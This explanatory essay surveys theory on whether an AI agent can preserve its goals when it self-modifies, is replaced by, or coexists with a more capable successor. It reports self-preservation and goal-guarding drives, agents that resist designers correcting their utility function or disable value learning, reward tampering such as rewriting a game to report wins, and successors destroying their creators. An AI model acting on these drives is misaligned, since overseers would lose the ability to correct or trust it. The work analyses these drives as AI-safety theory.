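# Whether an AI agent can preserve its goals by building a successor and staying in operation

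## Three ways for an AI to become more capable

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing actions likely to achieve it. Once such an agent is good enough at machine-learning research, it can produce an AI more capable than itself, which is usually called self-improvement. It has an obvious reason to do this, since capability helps with nearly any goal. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that self-improvement could lead to machines far more intelligent than people, and many later accounts of AI risk depend on it. Self-improvement also endangers the agent's own goal, because the improved AI may pursue a different one.

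The stock example in this field is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It would make more of them if it were more capable, and it can become more capable in three ways.

In self-modification, the agent changes its own code, hardware or weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training). Only the changed agent exists afterwards, so if the change damaged the goal, no agent with the old goal remains unless the earlier version kept a backup. In replacement, the agent (the original) builds a separate, more capable system (the successor) and then shuts down. Only the successor remains, so the old goal survives only if the successor pursues it. In coexistence, the original builds a successor and keeps running beside it. The original still has the goal, but the successor is more capable and may not share it.

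Coexistence looks attractive because an original that stays in operation still wants paperclips and can try to intervene if its successor goes wrong, though the successor would be more capable. If the original had been replaced, no agent with the old goal would be left to notice the problem.

Writers use words like "want" and "care" as shorthand when describing AI systems. The law professor Peter Salib notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that arguments of this kind work even if all such words are metaphors. The arguments require only that the systems plan well enough to act as if they had wants and fears.

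### Why an agent would guard its goals

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because doing so helps achieve a final goal. The paperclip AI might spend nearly all its time acquiring steel, but if plastic clips were cheaper, it could stop acquiring steel without losing anything it values.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent AI could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom adds in a note that giving a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choosing need not be easy. So if an AI builds a smarter successor, the added intelligence will not by itself lead the successor to share the AI's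 goal, and giving it that goal on purpose may be difficult.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already worked out much of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which he illustrated with a chess-playing robot. Its designers never gave it the goal of staying on, but it can't play chess when it is off, so it has a reason to resist being turned off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) groups resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways for an agent to gain power to achieve its goals.

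So the paperclip AI has an instrumental reason to become more capable and another to keep its final goal as it is, and the two can conflict. Omohundro described this conflict in a March 2008 talk, which he published in 2009 as *AGI-08 Talk*. A more efficient algorithm benefits the agent for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly alters its goals would make it behave badly, by its present standards, for just as long. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves. He expected them to study their own workings in detail and spell out goals that their designers had left implicit in an algorithm.

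Omohundro's example was an agent that loves books. A mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them, so it now works against its old goal. He put the general point in terms of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The best way to score highly on one utility function is to keep maximizing it rather than a different one.

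Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to pursue them in the future if it still has them. He restricts this argument to final goals because any sensible agent revises its instrumental goals as it learns.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent might save storage by deleting a part of its utility function that it never expects to use. It might also gain from adopting a new goal that others can see. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds a desire for costly retaliation to its utility function so that rivals leave it alone. In Bostrom's example, an agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain could make honouring its commitments a final goal and let its partners check. He also mentions agents whose final goals concern their own goals, such as an agent that wants to become compassionate.

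Omohundro called his exceptions odd cases. Bostrom's are less odd, since they could arise for any agent that has to bargain with others. That agents preserve their goals "by default" is about as strong a claim as the argument supports, and the argument concerns idealized planners. Theorists still dispute whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) raises the possibility that a highly intelligent system would swap its goals for ones that are easier to achieve.

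### Building a second system

Omohundro raised the coexistence option while considering whether designers could stop an AI from improving itself. They might deny it access to its own machine code, but a capable system would look for a way around the barrier. They might instead give it a kind of revulsion at the thought of altering its source code. Omohundro expected this to fail too, because the system would still look for a way to get the benefits of the change without modifying itself. It might build other systems that were improved versions of itself, or put the new algorithms into outside assistants and call on them whenever it needed a certain kind of computation. In the talk he used the phrase "proxy agents".

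A system with that revulsion can get around it by building a second system. An agent that worries about its goals has a better reason to build one, because doing so leaves its own code, and any goal in that code, unchanged.

Omohundro's two suggestions differ in how much they require of the original, though. An assistant that runs a computation on request may have no goals of its own, in which case it is a tool for the original. An improved version of the original is a second, more capable agent, and somebody has to get its goals right. Omohundro did not discuss this in the talk. He went on to say that trying to block every such route was hopeless and that designers should concentrate on making self-improving systems behave well.

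The original AI might lose little by staying as it is. Bostrom points out that cognitive enhancement has drawbacks, and that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. A successor would be such an expert if it were reliable. The paperclip AI could then remain a mediocre engineer and still see the paperclips made.

### Salib's argument that improved AIs threaten their originals

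Salib argues that most AIs that could improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. His thesis, first posted as a working paper (2023), is that improved AIs threaten their originals in the same way that smarter-than-human AIs threaten humans. The standard case for AI risk has three premises: capabilities and goals can vary independently, most final goals make dangerous instrumental goals useful, and it is hard to align a capable AI (to make it pursue the goals its maker intends). None of these premises requires the maker to be human, so Salib retells the paperclip story with an AI in the human's place. The paperclip AI builds a more powerful system to collect the world's steel. The new system begins to take apart the hardware on which the paperclip AI runs, and when the paperclip AI tries to disable it, the new system destroys its creator.

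The third premise matters most, because an AI might find alignment easier than people do. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, defines the successor alignment problem as the problem an AI has to solve to build more capable successors aligned to itself. An AI seems to start with an advantage, because it may be able to read and copy its own objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training, whereas human goals are complex and hard for people to state. Salib replies that this advantage is worth little if training left the AI with goals that differ from its objective function (goal misgeneralization), since it would then be copying the wrong thing.

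Salib accepts that an AI that had solved alignment could improve itself without that risk. He adds in a footnote that it might still become obsolete, but might gladly accept replacement by a more powerful system that was perfectly aligned to its highest priorities. His thesis therefore covers only AIs that can see the danger and cannot yet remove it. He expects this to be the usual situation because he thinks recognizing the risk is easier than improving AI, and improving AI is easier than aligning the result. He supports this ranking mostly by abstract argument.

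The steel story is a coexistence story, since the creator is still running when its creation turns on it. Two objections to coexistence follow.

The more obvious objection is that the original and its successor would compete for resources, since both need electricity, computer chips and metal. Salib calls two agents independent when either can achieve its final goal without the other achieving its own, and he considers it trivial that independent agents compete for resources and have an incentive to disempower or destroy one another. The successor is more capable, so the original should expect to lose. A successor could be better at making paperclips by any outside measure and still be a disaster for the AI that built it. Bostrom offers a historical parallel in the handloom weavers, who had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanized looms even though the looms made textile production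 more efficient. How far the objection applies depends on the agents' goals, however, because two agents that both want paperclips to exist, whoever makes them, are not independent in Salib's sense.

The other objection applies even to those two. Agents with the same final goal can adopt conflicting instrumental goals. Each has a reason to keep itself running and to control resources, and a more capable agent may choose plans that its maker would never have chosen. Suppose the successor calculates that dismantling the original's servers for spare parts would produce more paperclips. The original ought to agree if it shares the goal and believes the calculation, but it will resist if it doubts the successor's judgement or suspects that the successor has a different goal. The objection therefore depends on a source of disagreement besides the final goal, most obviously differing beliefs or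 a lack of trust.

### Goals and personal identity

Salib's argument is about preserving goal content, so it applies to an AI that improves itself even if the improved AI is still the same AI and therefore not a rival. He says in a footnote that this lets him ignore puzzles about identity, such as whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced (the ship of Theseus). The paperclip AI has to decide based on what will happen to paperclips. If a more capable AI would neglect them, the paperclip AI should neither create that AI nor turn into it.

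Bostrom reaches a similar view by considering what software can do. A program can move to another machine or copy itself exactly, and an advanced one might swap memories and rebuild much of its own architecture. Such an agent need not place much importance on whether one particular copy survives. Bostrom suggests that keeping the same final goals would be a key part of survival for it. He thinks humans tend to care more about staying alive than about keeping the same goals, because staying alive is usually among their final goals.

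Identity does matter to an agent whose final goal mentions the agent itself, such as "that I make paperclips". If the successor does not count as "I", the paperclips it makes are worth nothing to the original agent.

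## What it takes for a goal to be preserved

An agent that wants to preserve its goal might want to keep having the goal, want at least one agent to have it, or want the world to turn out as the goal requires. If the original chooses to coexist with its successor, it immediately ensures that it still has the goal itself, but it doesn't ensure anything else.

Suppose the paperclip AI builds a successor to run its factory, but training gives the successor the goal of holding as much steel as possible. The original still has the goal of making paperclips, since nobody has changed its code. But the factory stops making them because the successor no longer sends steel to the wire machines. A year later, the successor dismantles the original's servers, leaving no agent with the goal of making paperclips.

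As long as the original runs, at least one agent has the goal, namely the original itself. But coexistence alone gives the goal no way to outlast the original. Replacement carries different risks. If the successor wants paperclips, the goal survives even though the original is gone, and the world gets more paperclips than before. A stamping machine with no goals could even keep making paperclips after every agent that wanted them had disappeared.

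If an AI's goal is for paperclips to exist, whoever makes them, then it values only the paperclips for their own sake, and its desire for them is a means to getting them made. Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to protect its goals assumes that the agent considers future outcomes and judges them by its current goal.

### Judging the future by the present goal

Everitt and colleagues made that assumption explicit and proved what follows with and without it. At each step, their agent chooses an action, receives an observation from its environment, and adds both to its history. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores it expects over all future steps. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1, so a perfect score at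 every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ).

In the formal model, every action has two parts to allow self-modification. One part affects the world, and the other sets the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. An agent that does not modify itself selects its current policy or utility function again. The agent can make any change at any time, which is more than a real system could do. If even this agent refrains from harmful changes, an agent with fewer opportunities should refrain too.

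They then define three agents. When calculating the value of an action, the agents differ in the utility function they use to score future steps and the policy they assume will choose their future actions.

| Agent | Utility function that scores future steps | Policy assumed to choose future actions | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each step | Its present policy | Changes its utility function to one that is easy to satisfy |
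| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy, even after a change | Has no preference between changing itself and not |
| Realistic | Its present one | The policy it will really have by then | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present utility function |

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and whose utility is a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

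Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9, that the agent averages 0.6 a step by playing properly, and that it would average only 0.1, by its present standard, if it stopped caring about winning. Continuing to play properly is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6. The hedonistic agent values changing its utility function at 10, because its future self will give everything a perfect score. The ignorant agent values the change at 6, the same as playing on, because it expects to keep playing well afterwards. The realistic agent values the change at only 1.5, which is 0.6 for the present step plus 0.9 × 1 for all later steps, so it leaves its utility function alone.

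The theorems generalize this. The hedonistic agent can do no better than to always select the utility function that returns 1. Under some technical conditions, self-modification does not change the value that the ignorant agent calculates, so the agent may damage itself by accident. If the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its first utility function. This guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so the agent might adopt a policy that would act badly in situations it never reaches.

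The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He required that the agent modify itself only if doing so strictly increased value, because he reasoned that it would otherwise have no reason to change. Everitt and colleagues dropped that requirement. Their realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties between options of equal value.

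They concede that one part of their result is "nearly tautological", because an agent that maximizes its initial utility function will naturally do well by that function. The useful part is the two conditions: the agent has to foresee how a change would affect its later behaviour, and judge that behaviour by its present utility function. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020) gives much the same conditions, describing an entity fixated on maximizing its utility function and intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter it. A planner that lacks either may not protect its goal.

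Meeting both conditions can cause problems. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function and try to correct it, the realistic agent will resist. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent will have an incentive to switch the learning off. The result also doesn't cover tampering with the evidence. The chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it might rewrite the chess program to report wins. It would then have preserved its utility function without continuing to play good chess.

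The model contains only one agent, which knows exactly which policy it is selecting for itself. A successor would be part of the environment, so the original agent would have to predict its behaviour from general beliefs about the world. A realistic agent could therefore reliably keep its own utility function and still build a successor with a different one. Whether it would do so depends on how well it predicted the successor's behaviour.

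### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons.

1. The instrumental convergence thesis is about means-rationality. It is supposed to hold for agents with almost any final goal, so it can't rely on an agent having good reasons for its goal.
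2. An agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a required means to a goal that it has.
3. Until it abandons its goal, an agent can take every step towards the goal that the moment calls for.
4. After it abandons the goal, the goal is no longer its own, so means-rationality doesn't require it to do anything about that goal.

An agent that abandons its goal is therefore not means-irrational at any time. Southan and his co-authors accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AIs will drop their goals. They claim only that an AI that dropped its goal would not be making a mistake about means.

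Critics have tested this on a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. By the argument above, she is never irrational, because she works towards the goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second, when she does no painting.

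One objection is that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall and knew that the wall would not be blue unless she pressed it, so she rejected a necessary means to her goal.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that means-rationality normally forbids an agent from ensuring now that it will later lack some means to its goal. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. An agent that gives up its goal will fail to achieve that goal only after giving it up, so the agent never fails at a goal it still has.

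The critics answer that failure is the wrong test of irrationality. A person can take every sensible step and still fail through bad luck, or be irrational before any failure has occurred. If Marian threw her only brush into the river on the first evening, she would be irrational then, whatever she wanted the next morning. Losing the goal seems no different from losing the brush, since she can foresee that either would leave the wall unpainted.

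The example reflects a disagreement about what having a goal involves. An agent might score every future moment by what it wants today or by what it will want at that moment. An unpainted wall on the second day counts as a loss if Marian judges it by what she wants today, but not if she judges it by what she will want on the second day. Some critics compare the timing argument to Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent for this reason. The comparison isn't exact, because the hedonistic agent actively seeks a goal that is easy to satisfy, while Southan argues only that giving up a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied.

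For predicting AI behaviour, the critics have the better case. A system that plans over long periods by a fixed standard will treat the loss of that standard as an obstacle, and the systems that Omohundro and Bostrom worried about plan in this way. Southan allows that an AI might have such preferences, but replies that the prediction then depends on how people build the AI, and no longer on rationality alone. If so, the thesis is considerably narrower than intended, since it was meant to cover nearly every intelligent agent.

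The argument also relies on a step from "irrational at no time" to "not irrational", which some philosophers of action would question. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. The idea comes from work on how people pursue ends over time, not from work on AI. It doesn't settle Marian's case, since she has the goal for only half of the period.

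### An original that still has its goal

The timing argument works only if the agent no longer has the goal when the failure comes, so the dispute changes if the agent stays in operation alongside its successor. Suppose Marian wants a blue wall but hires a faster painter, even though she has good reason to believe the painter will make it white. On the second day, the wall is white because of her decision, and she still wants it blue.

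An original agent that builds a successor that gets in its way is in the same position. It wants paperclips both when it builds the successor and when the successor takes the steel. So even someone who accepts the timing argument should agree that the original chose the wrong means, provided that it could have foreseen the result. This is an inference, since the dispute is about a single agent that changes its own goal. If the inference is right, the case for caution about successors doesn't depend on who wins that dispute.

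The timing argument would matter most for self-modification. If a paperclip AI rewrote itself to want thumbtacks, it would no longer have the paperclip goal, so there would be no goal for the change to frustrate, and by Southan's reasoning it would have done nothing irrational. Replacement is less clear, because an original that has shut down has no goals of any kind. What is missing then is the whole agent, whereas Southan's exception is for cases in which the missing means is the goal itself.

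Coexistence could also end with the successor destroying the original. If the successor obstructs the original for a year, the original spends that year failing at a goal it still has, but if the successor destroys it on the first day, no agent is left with a frustrated goal. Extending the exception to cover the agent's death would therefore imply that building the more dangerous successor was the smaller mistake, or no mistake at all, which seems like a good reason not to extend it.

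### When changing a goal serves it

An agent that judges everything by its present goal sometimes does best by changing that goal, usually because of how other agents will respond. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that probably cover most such cases: the AI expects that changing its utility function will lead to better results by the old one, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. In one of the paper's examples, two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that visibly gave itself a strong aversion to receiving less than $80 would probably get $80. If both agents did this, neither would get anything.

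In a stranger example, an AI whose goal is to increase the number of paperclips expects to meet hostile agents. It openly changes itself so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it. This serves the AI's old goal, since green paperclips are still paperclips, even though its enemies never shared that goal and the AI now suffers from the result.

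A series of such changes can also go badly wrong. Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI form an alliance and, to make it binding, each changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. Both expect this to produce more of each. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its utility function. They agree because, with both products weighted equally, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The AI that originally wanted paperclips now wants to rid the universe of them, even though each change was the best choice by the utility function it had at the time.

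Miller and colleagues suggest that, as a safeguard, an AI making its first change could also make itself unwilling to accept any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. But an ally has reasons to be suspicious of arrangements that favour the old goal. The thumbtack AI won't much trust a partner whose new fondness for thumbtacks is easy to erase, or one that may have hidden a program in its own code to switch it back later. The AI making the change would have to use resources to reassure its allies, which makes the change less attractive.

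How much an AI changes its goal therefore depends on the other agents around it. An AI that is by far the most powerful agent does not need to win over the others, so it keeps its goal. With a few powerful neighbours, it will probably make some changes. Where many AIs with the same technology compete for the means of survival and fail to coordinate, Miller and colleagues expect each to give up nearly all of its original goal in favour of whatever best influences the others. An AI could survive such competition with almost nothing left of the goal it was trying to protect.

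Miller and colleagues don't apply this to successors, but building one could create the conditions they describe. An original with no powerful neighbours would now have one, and if the successor could read the original's code, it could also observe the original's utility function. The original might then gain by changing its goal, for example to convince the successor that it was no threat. So coexistence ensures that the original has its goal when the successor starts running, but not that it will still want to keep it.

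### Agents whose goals nobody knows

All these cases depend on what a particular agent wants. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He represents desires as a function that gives each way the world might turn out a number, which is higher the better that outcome satisfies the agent's desires. He then assigns probabilities over all such functions and works out which option the agent is likely to choose in a given decision. An option counts as favoured if the agent is more likely to choose it than some of the alternatives, even if the probability of choosing it is below 50%.

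Even on these terms, Gallow finds a bias towards desire preservation, as Bostrom had conjectured, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of the paper, also reports a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but none towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

On Gallow's account, an AI agent deciding whether to build a successor will tend to have a reason to keep its goal, even when nobody knows what that goal is, but the same is not true of a reason to become more capable.

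The draft includes an exception to the tendency to preserve goals that involves no other agents. An agent wants only to press the left-hand button of two, as many times as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing the right-hand button switches its desire back. The agent can't press the left-hand button even once without losing its desire to press it, so it does best to let its desires change.

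One critic objected that Gallow's models leave out the most important kind of action, putting oneself in a better position to pursue one's goals later. Gallow replied that he had started with simple decisions and extended the results to sequences of decisions, where much depends on how the agent handles its own plans. A resolute agent makes a plan and sticks to it, while a sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and plans around that, much as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. A resolute agent has less reason to guard against a change in its desires, because it would carry out its plan anyway.

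Gallow also warns that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would demand too much and probably fail. Protecting a goal can require sacrifices too. If the only safe course were never to build a successor, the paperclip AI would have to weigh that safety against the paperclips a good successor could make.

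## Goals that refer to the agent itself

An AI might want paperclips to exist, or it might want to make paperclips itself. Paperclips made by a successor count only toward the first goal. While the AI works alone, it has no reason to distinguish the two goals, since it made every paperclip in its factory. Once a successor is running, the two goals can lead to opposite choices.

The goal "that I make paperclips" is self-referential because it mentions the agent that holds it, whereas the goal "that paperclips exist" is impartial because it doesn't matter who brings the result about. Philosophers call self-referential preferences indexical, or *de se* ("about oneself"), because "I" refers to whoever uses the word.

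### The same words in two agents

Suppose the original copies the goal "that I make paperclips" word for word into its successor. In the successor, "I" refers to the successor, so the two agents have different goals. In Salib's version, each agent's objective function counts only the paperclips that agent makes. The original has then created "a direct competitor, and a more capable one", which will maximize its own production by eliminating the original as a rival for resources.

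*Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions* (Skalse, 2018) makes a similar point about agents with identical code. If two copies of an agent that wants to gain resources share an environment, each pushes the environment towards a different state. Robert Miles explained in a reply that a goal mentioning "me" doesn't assign a number to any state of the world until somebody specifies which agent has the goal. Another reply, by a user called Vaniver, imagined two clones, Alice and Bob, who each want dollars in their own wallet. They fight over dollars because their goals refer to different wallets after the cloning.

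A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post about how selfishness might work in an AI or a person, *Where do selfish values come from?*, compared this to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where to find some data. The same number leads to different data on a computer with different files.

The original and its successor are independent in Salib's sense even if their goals are worded identically, because the successor can make many paperclips while the original makes none.

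An original agent and its successor compete only if both need the same scarce resource. Salib treats their independence as enough to make them competitors, but with unlimited metal, each could make paperclips forever without interfering with the other.

### Dividing 100 units of metal

Suppose there are only 100 units of metal. The original makes one paperclip from each unit, and the successor makes three.

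| Division of the metal | Clips the original makes | Clips the successor makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original builds no successor | 100 | None | 100 |
| Equal split | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| The successor takes everything | 0 | 300 | 300 |

If the original keeps *x* units, the two agents together make *x* + 3(100 − *x*) = 300 − 2*x* paperclips. Every unit the original keeps therefore reduces the total by two. If both agents have the impartial goal and accept these figures, both want the successor to have all the metal.

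An original with the self-referential goal cares only about the paperclips it makes itself. If it splits the metal equally with its successor, its output falls from 100 to 50. If the successor takes all the metal, the original makes none, even though the world then has three times as many paperclips. At best, the successor leaves the metal alone and the original makes 100, the same as if it had never built a successor, so building one is a mistake if there is any chance of losing metal.

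The two agents might also have different sorts of goal. If the original's goal is impartial and the successor's is self-referential, the successor will try to take all the metal to make 300 paperclips itself, and the original should let it. If the original's goal is self-referential and the successor's is impartial, the successor will still try to take all the metal, because its goal ranks 300 paperclips above 200, and the original will make none. In this example, whether the successor threatens the original's goal depends on whether that goal is impartial or self-referential.

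The successor's goal matters more if the original is better than the successor at something. Suppose only the original can operate an old machine, which makes four paperclips per unit from up to 10 units of metal. An impartial successor would leave the original those 10 units, for a total of 310 paperclips. A self-referential successor would take them and make 300. For an impartial original, the self-referential successor is slightly worse but still worth building, since the original could have made only 130 paperclips alone.

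### What the successor would have to hand over

An original agent whose goal refers to itself could still gain from a successor that was certain to share what it produced. Suppose the original's goal is "that I own paperclips", and a paperclip counts once it reaches the original's warehouse. If the two agents split the metal equally, the original makes 50 paperclips and needs more than 50 of the successor's 150 to beat the 100 it could have made alone. If the successor takes all the metal, the original needs more than 100 of the 300 it makes.

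The original also has to trust the successor to hand over the paperclips. Suppose the successor takes all the metal and promises 150 paperclips, and the original thinks the successor will keep the promise with probability *q*. The original then expects 150*q* paperclips, which is more than 100 only if *q* is above two-thirds. A successor that also wants to own paperclips loses one with each one it hands over, so it has a reason to break the promise once it can.

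If the goal is "that I make paperclips", the successor's paperclips don't count, even if they are stored in the original's warehouse. The successor would have to give the original something to use in its own production. Returning metal would at most restore the original's 100 units, enough for 100 paperclips. To raise output above that, the successor would have to find more metal or supply better tools. If the original keeps 50 units, the tools would have to more than double its output per unit. At 2.5 paperclips per unit, it would make 125.

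Outside rules might provide the guarantee. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on economic institutions for artificial agents, considers an exact copy of an agent's planning ability when the computing power to run it is scarce. In an ordinary market, the copy becomes a new supplier and collects the payment for the tasks it does. Under "copy-and-clear", the original owner licenses the ability, and a temporary executor with no account performs each task and then disappears. Under "fission and selective succession", the copy and the original belong to the same lineage. All members of the lineage share the duty to complete a task, but only the one that performs it can claim the payment.

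An original that wants income should prefer copy-and-clear, because the original then keeps the rights to the ability and faces no new competitor for the payments. None of these schemes would satisfy an original that wants to do the work itself.

The original might not need a guarantee if it replaced "I" with its own name before copying the goal. The successor would then want the original to make paperclips. Another commenter on Dai's post described a similar possibility, in which a selfish agent writes a more powerful AI that cares about that agent. Such a successor would leave the original all the metal and look for ways to get it more. But the successor's own ability to make three paperclips per unit would go unused, since only the original's paperclips would count. The original would also have to be sure that the successor would keep applying the name to the right agent, for instance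 after somebody moved the original to new hardware.

Salib considers making both agents optimize a single objective function that runs on shared hardware and stores its output in one place. Every paperclip would then add to the same score, whichever agent made it. He doesn't think this solves the problem, because the agents may have learned to care about something other than the score.

### Exact copies

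Salib sees two risks for an AI in making exact copies of itself, even though copying avoids the need to train a successor. He imagines an AI that makes millions of copies to work in parallel, and he accepts that their goals would be identical to its own. But large groups, such as corporations and governments, often behave in ways that diverge from their members' goals. And if the AI has a self-referential goal, he argues, a copy with that goal would compete with the original.

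His example of such a goal is "maximize the metal that AI1 bends", where AI1 is the original. Taken literally, this goal refers to one particular agent, so a copy would want AI1 to bend metal and would have no reason to compete with it. The argument works only if the goal is "maximize the metal that I bend".

If an agent's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips it makes itself, its copies are rivals even though they are no more capable than the original. Suppose there are 100 units of metal, each enough for one paperclip. One copy that took half the metal would cut the original's output to 50 paperclips, and 99 copies sharing equally with it would cut its output to one. The total would still be 100. If the original instead valued all paperclips equally, whoever made them, it would have no reason to oppose the copies, but it would gain from them only if it had more metal than it could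 process alone.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, imagines somebody transferring an agent across a network and forgetting to delete the original. The scenario draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, known for thought experiments about copying and dividing people. According to the survey, the copies' interests would coincide if they "mirror rewards", meaning that their rewards are identical and depend only on objective information they share. Copies would meet this condition if they both read a single tally for the whole factory rather than each counting their own paperclips.

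An agent with a self-referential goal may have a reason to change that goal before copying itself. The discussion of Dai's post includes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist would prefer that copy to choose the two units. Afterwards, the copy will choose the one unit, because it no longer values the other copy's pleasure. The egoist therefore has a reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent first. It has this reason because it judges the future by what it wants now, which is also why agents usually have reason to preserve their goals.

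How copies would behave depends on how the selfishness works. Dai describes three designs:

- An agent that values its own perceptions. Its copies care about different perceptions from the start.
- An agent with a fixed goal that includes a detailed description of itself. Its copies remain allies, because the description means the same thing in each of them.
- An agent that begins by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. Its copies become rivals as soon as their cameras show them different things.

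Dai argues that only the agent with the fixed description would have no reason to change its own design.

Sufficiently intelligent copies might avoid the conflict. A commenter on Skalse's post, cousin_it, argued that a very smart agent would modify itself at startup, before observing anything. It would adopt a sum of all the copies' selfish utilities, each weighted by the agent's probability of being that copy. With two equally productive copies, each weight is one-half, so neither copy would care which of them got the metal or waste any of it on a fight.

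Skalse replied that any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate if they would lose less by enforcing cooperation than through conflict, so the argument would apply to agents in general. Cousin_it answered that copies have an advantage because they reason identically until they observe something. Another commenter, Chris van Merwijk, objected that an agent might not know it had copies, might be unable to reprogram itself without observing anything, or might have an architecture that made its goal hard to change. Cousin_it then said that the argument was mostly about idealized agents.

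The argument is weaker still for a successor, which has different code and won't reason identically. An original that stays in operation also knows which of the two it is, so it has no reason to give itself even odds of turning out to be the successor. If it did give itself those odds, it would expect to make 150 paperclips if the successor took everything, and so would want to build a successor.

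Some self-referential preferences are easier to satisfy. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes an intuition called "identical copy immortality", on which extra copies of oneself add little value and destroying some of them does little harm as long as one copy survives. An AI with this preference would have little reason to fight its copies once one of them was safe. But a more capable successor isn't an identical copy, so its survival wouldn't satisfy the preference.

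A commenter on the forum version of Salib's paper suggested that an AI could delete each copy after a short time or when it finishes a task, and make no copies of copies. This would leave the copies little time to develop different goals. It would help less with self-referential goals, because a copy that wants to be the one making paperclips is a rival as soon as it starts running, and it has a reason to resist deletion.

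### Whether training makes self-referential goals the default

Salib thinks self-referential goals are "likely to be the default". An AI would learn very little from an objective function that rewarded it whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip, and much more from one that rewarded it only for the paperclips it made itself. The goal the AI learns may differ from the objective function, but the two must correlate, so he expects the learned goal to be self-referential too.

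Salib is right that an AI can learn from reward only if the reward varies with what it does. But designers can create such a reward without mentioning the AI in its definition. Imagine a simulated factory that contains one AI, with a reward equal to the number of paperclips in a box at the end of the day. Only the AI can put paperclips in the box, so the reward depends on its actions. The AI would learn just as much from this reward as from one for "paperclips made by this AI", because the two rewards are the same number every day.

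For the same reason, the required correlation doesn't show which goal the AI learned. The impartial goal "that there are paperclips in the box" and the self-referential goal "that I put paperclips in the box" match the reward equally well. To distinguish them, the designers would need to include days when another agent fills the box. If the AI gets the reward on those days, its training fits the impartial goal better. If it gets nothing, the self-referential goal fits better. An AI that had always worked alone might first encounter a difference between the two goals when it built a successor.

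The case for self-referential goals is stronger if an AI learns to want the reward itself. Linda Linsefors pointed out in a comment on Skalse's post that two such AIs would each pursue their own reward signal, and the two signals are physically distinct. Van Merwijk went further and argued that almost any two copies would have different utility functions because they were in different places. Another commenter, philh, replied that the copies could be taking different actions to serve the same utility function, as two AIs at opposite ends of a factory might both be trying to fill one box. But location does matter if the goal concerns an AI's own inputs, such as the number of paperclips its camera shows. Copies with such a goal would conflict even if they had no concept of "I".

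Competition between AIs could also favour selfish ones. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from* imagined agents with many different decision rules, which could spend effort to raise or lower their own or one another's chances of survival. The commenter expected that after a few generations, the survivors would mostly be agents that helped themselves, along with a few small groups whose members helped one another. Noise would tend to break up these groups. This thought experiment could apply to AIs that compete for customers or computing power, but not to an AI that trains alone, because it has no rivals.

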